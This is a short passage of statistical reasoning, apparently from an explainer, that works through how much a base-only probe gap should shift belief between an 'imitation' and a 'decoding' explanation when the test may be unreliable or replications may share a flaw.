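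These figures assume a reliable test. If there is instead a 30% chance, under either explanation, that tuning made the probe worse, which alone would produce an apparent base-only gap, the probability of seeing that gap becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% under imitation and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% under decoding. The gap then raises the odds of imitation by a factor of only about 1.6, which moves the first researcher from 50% to 61%. The larger shift applies again if a check shows that tuning did not make the probe worse.

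If the two results are independent, a second matched pair with the same result would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Two pairs tested with the same questions, prompt and probe could share a flaw, and the second result would then raise the odds by much less.
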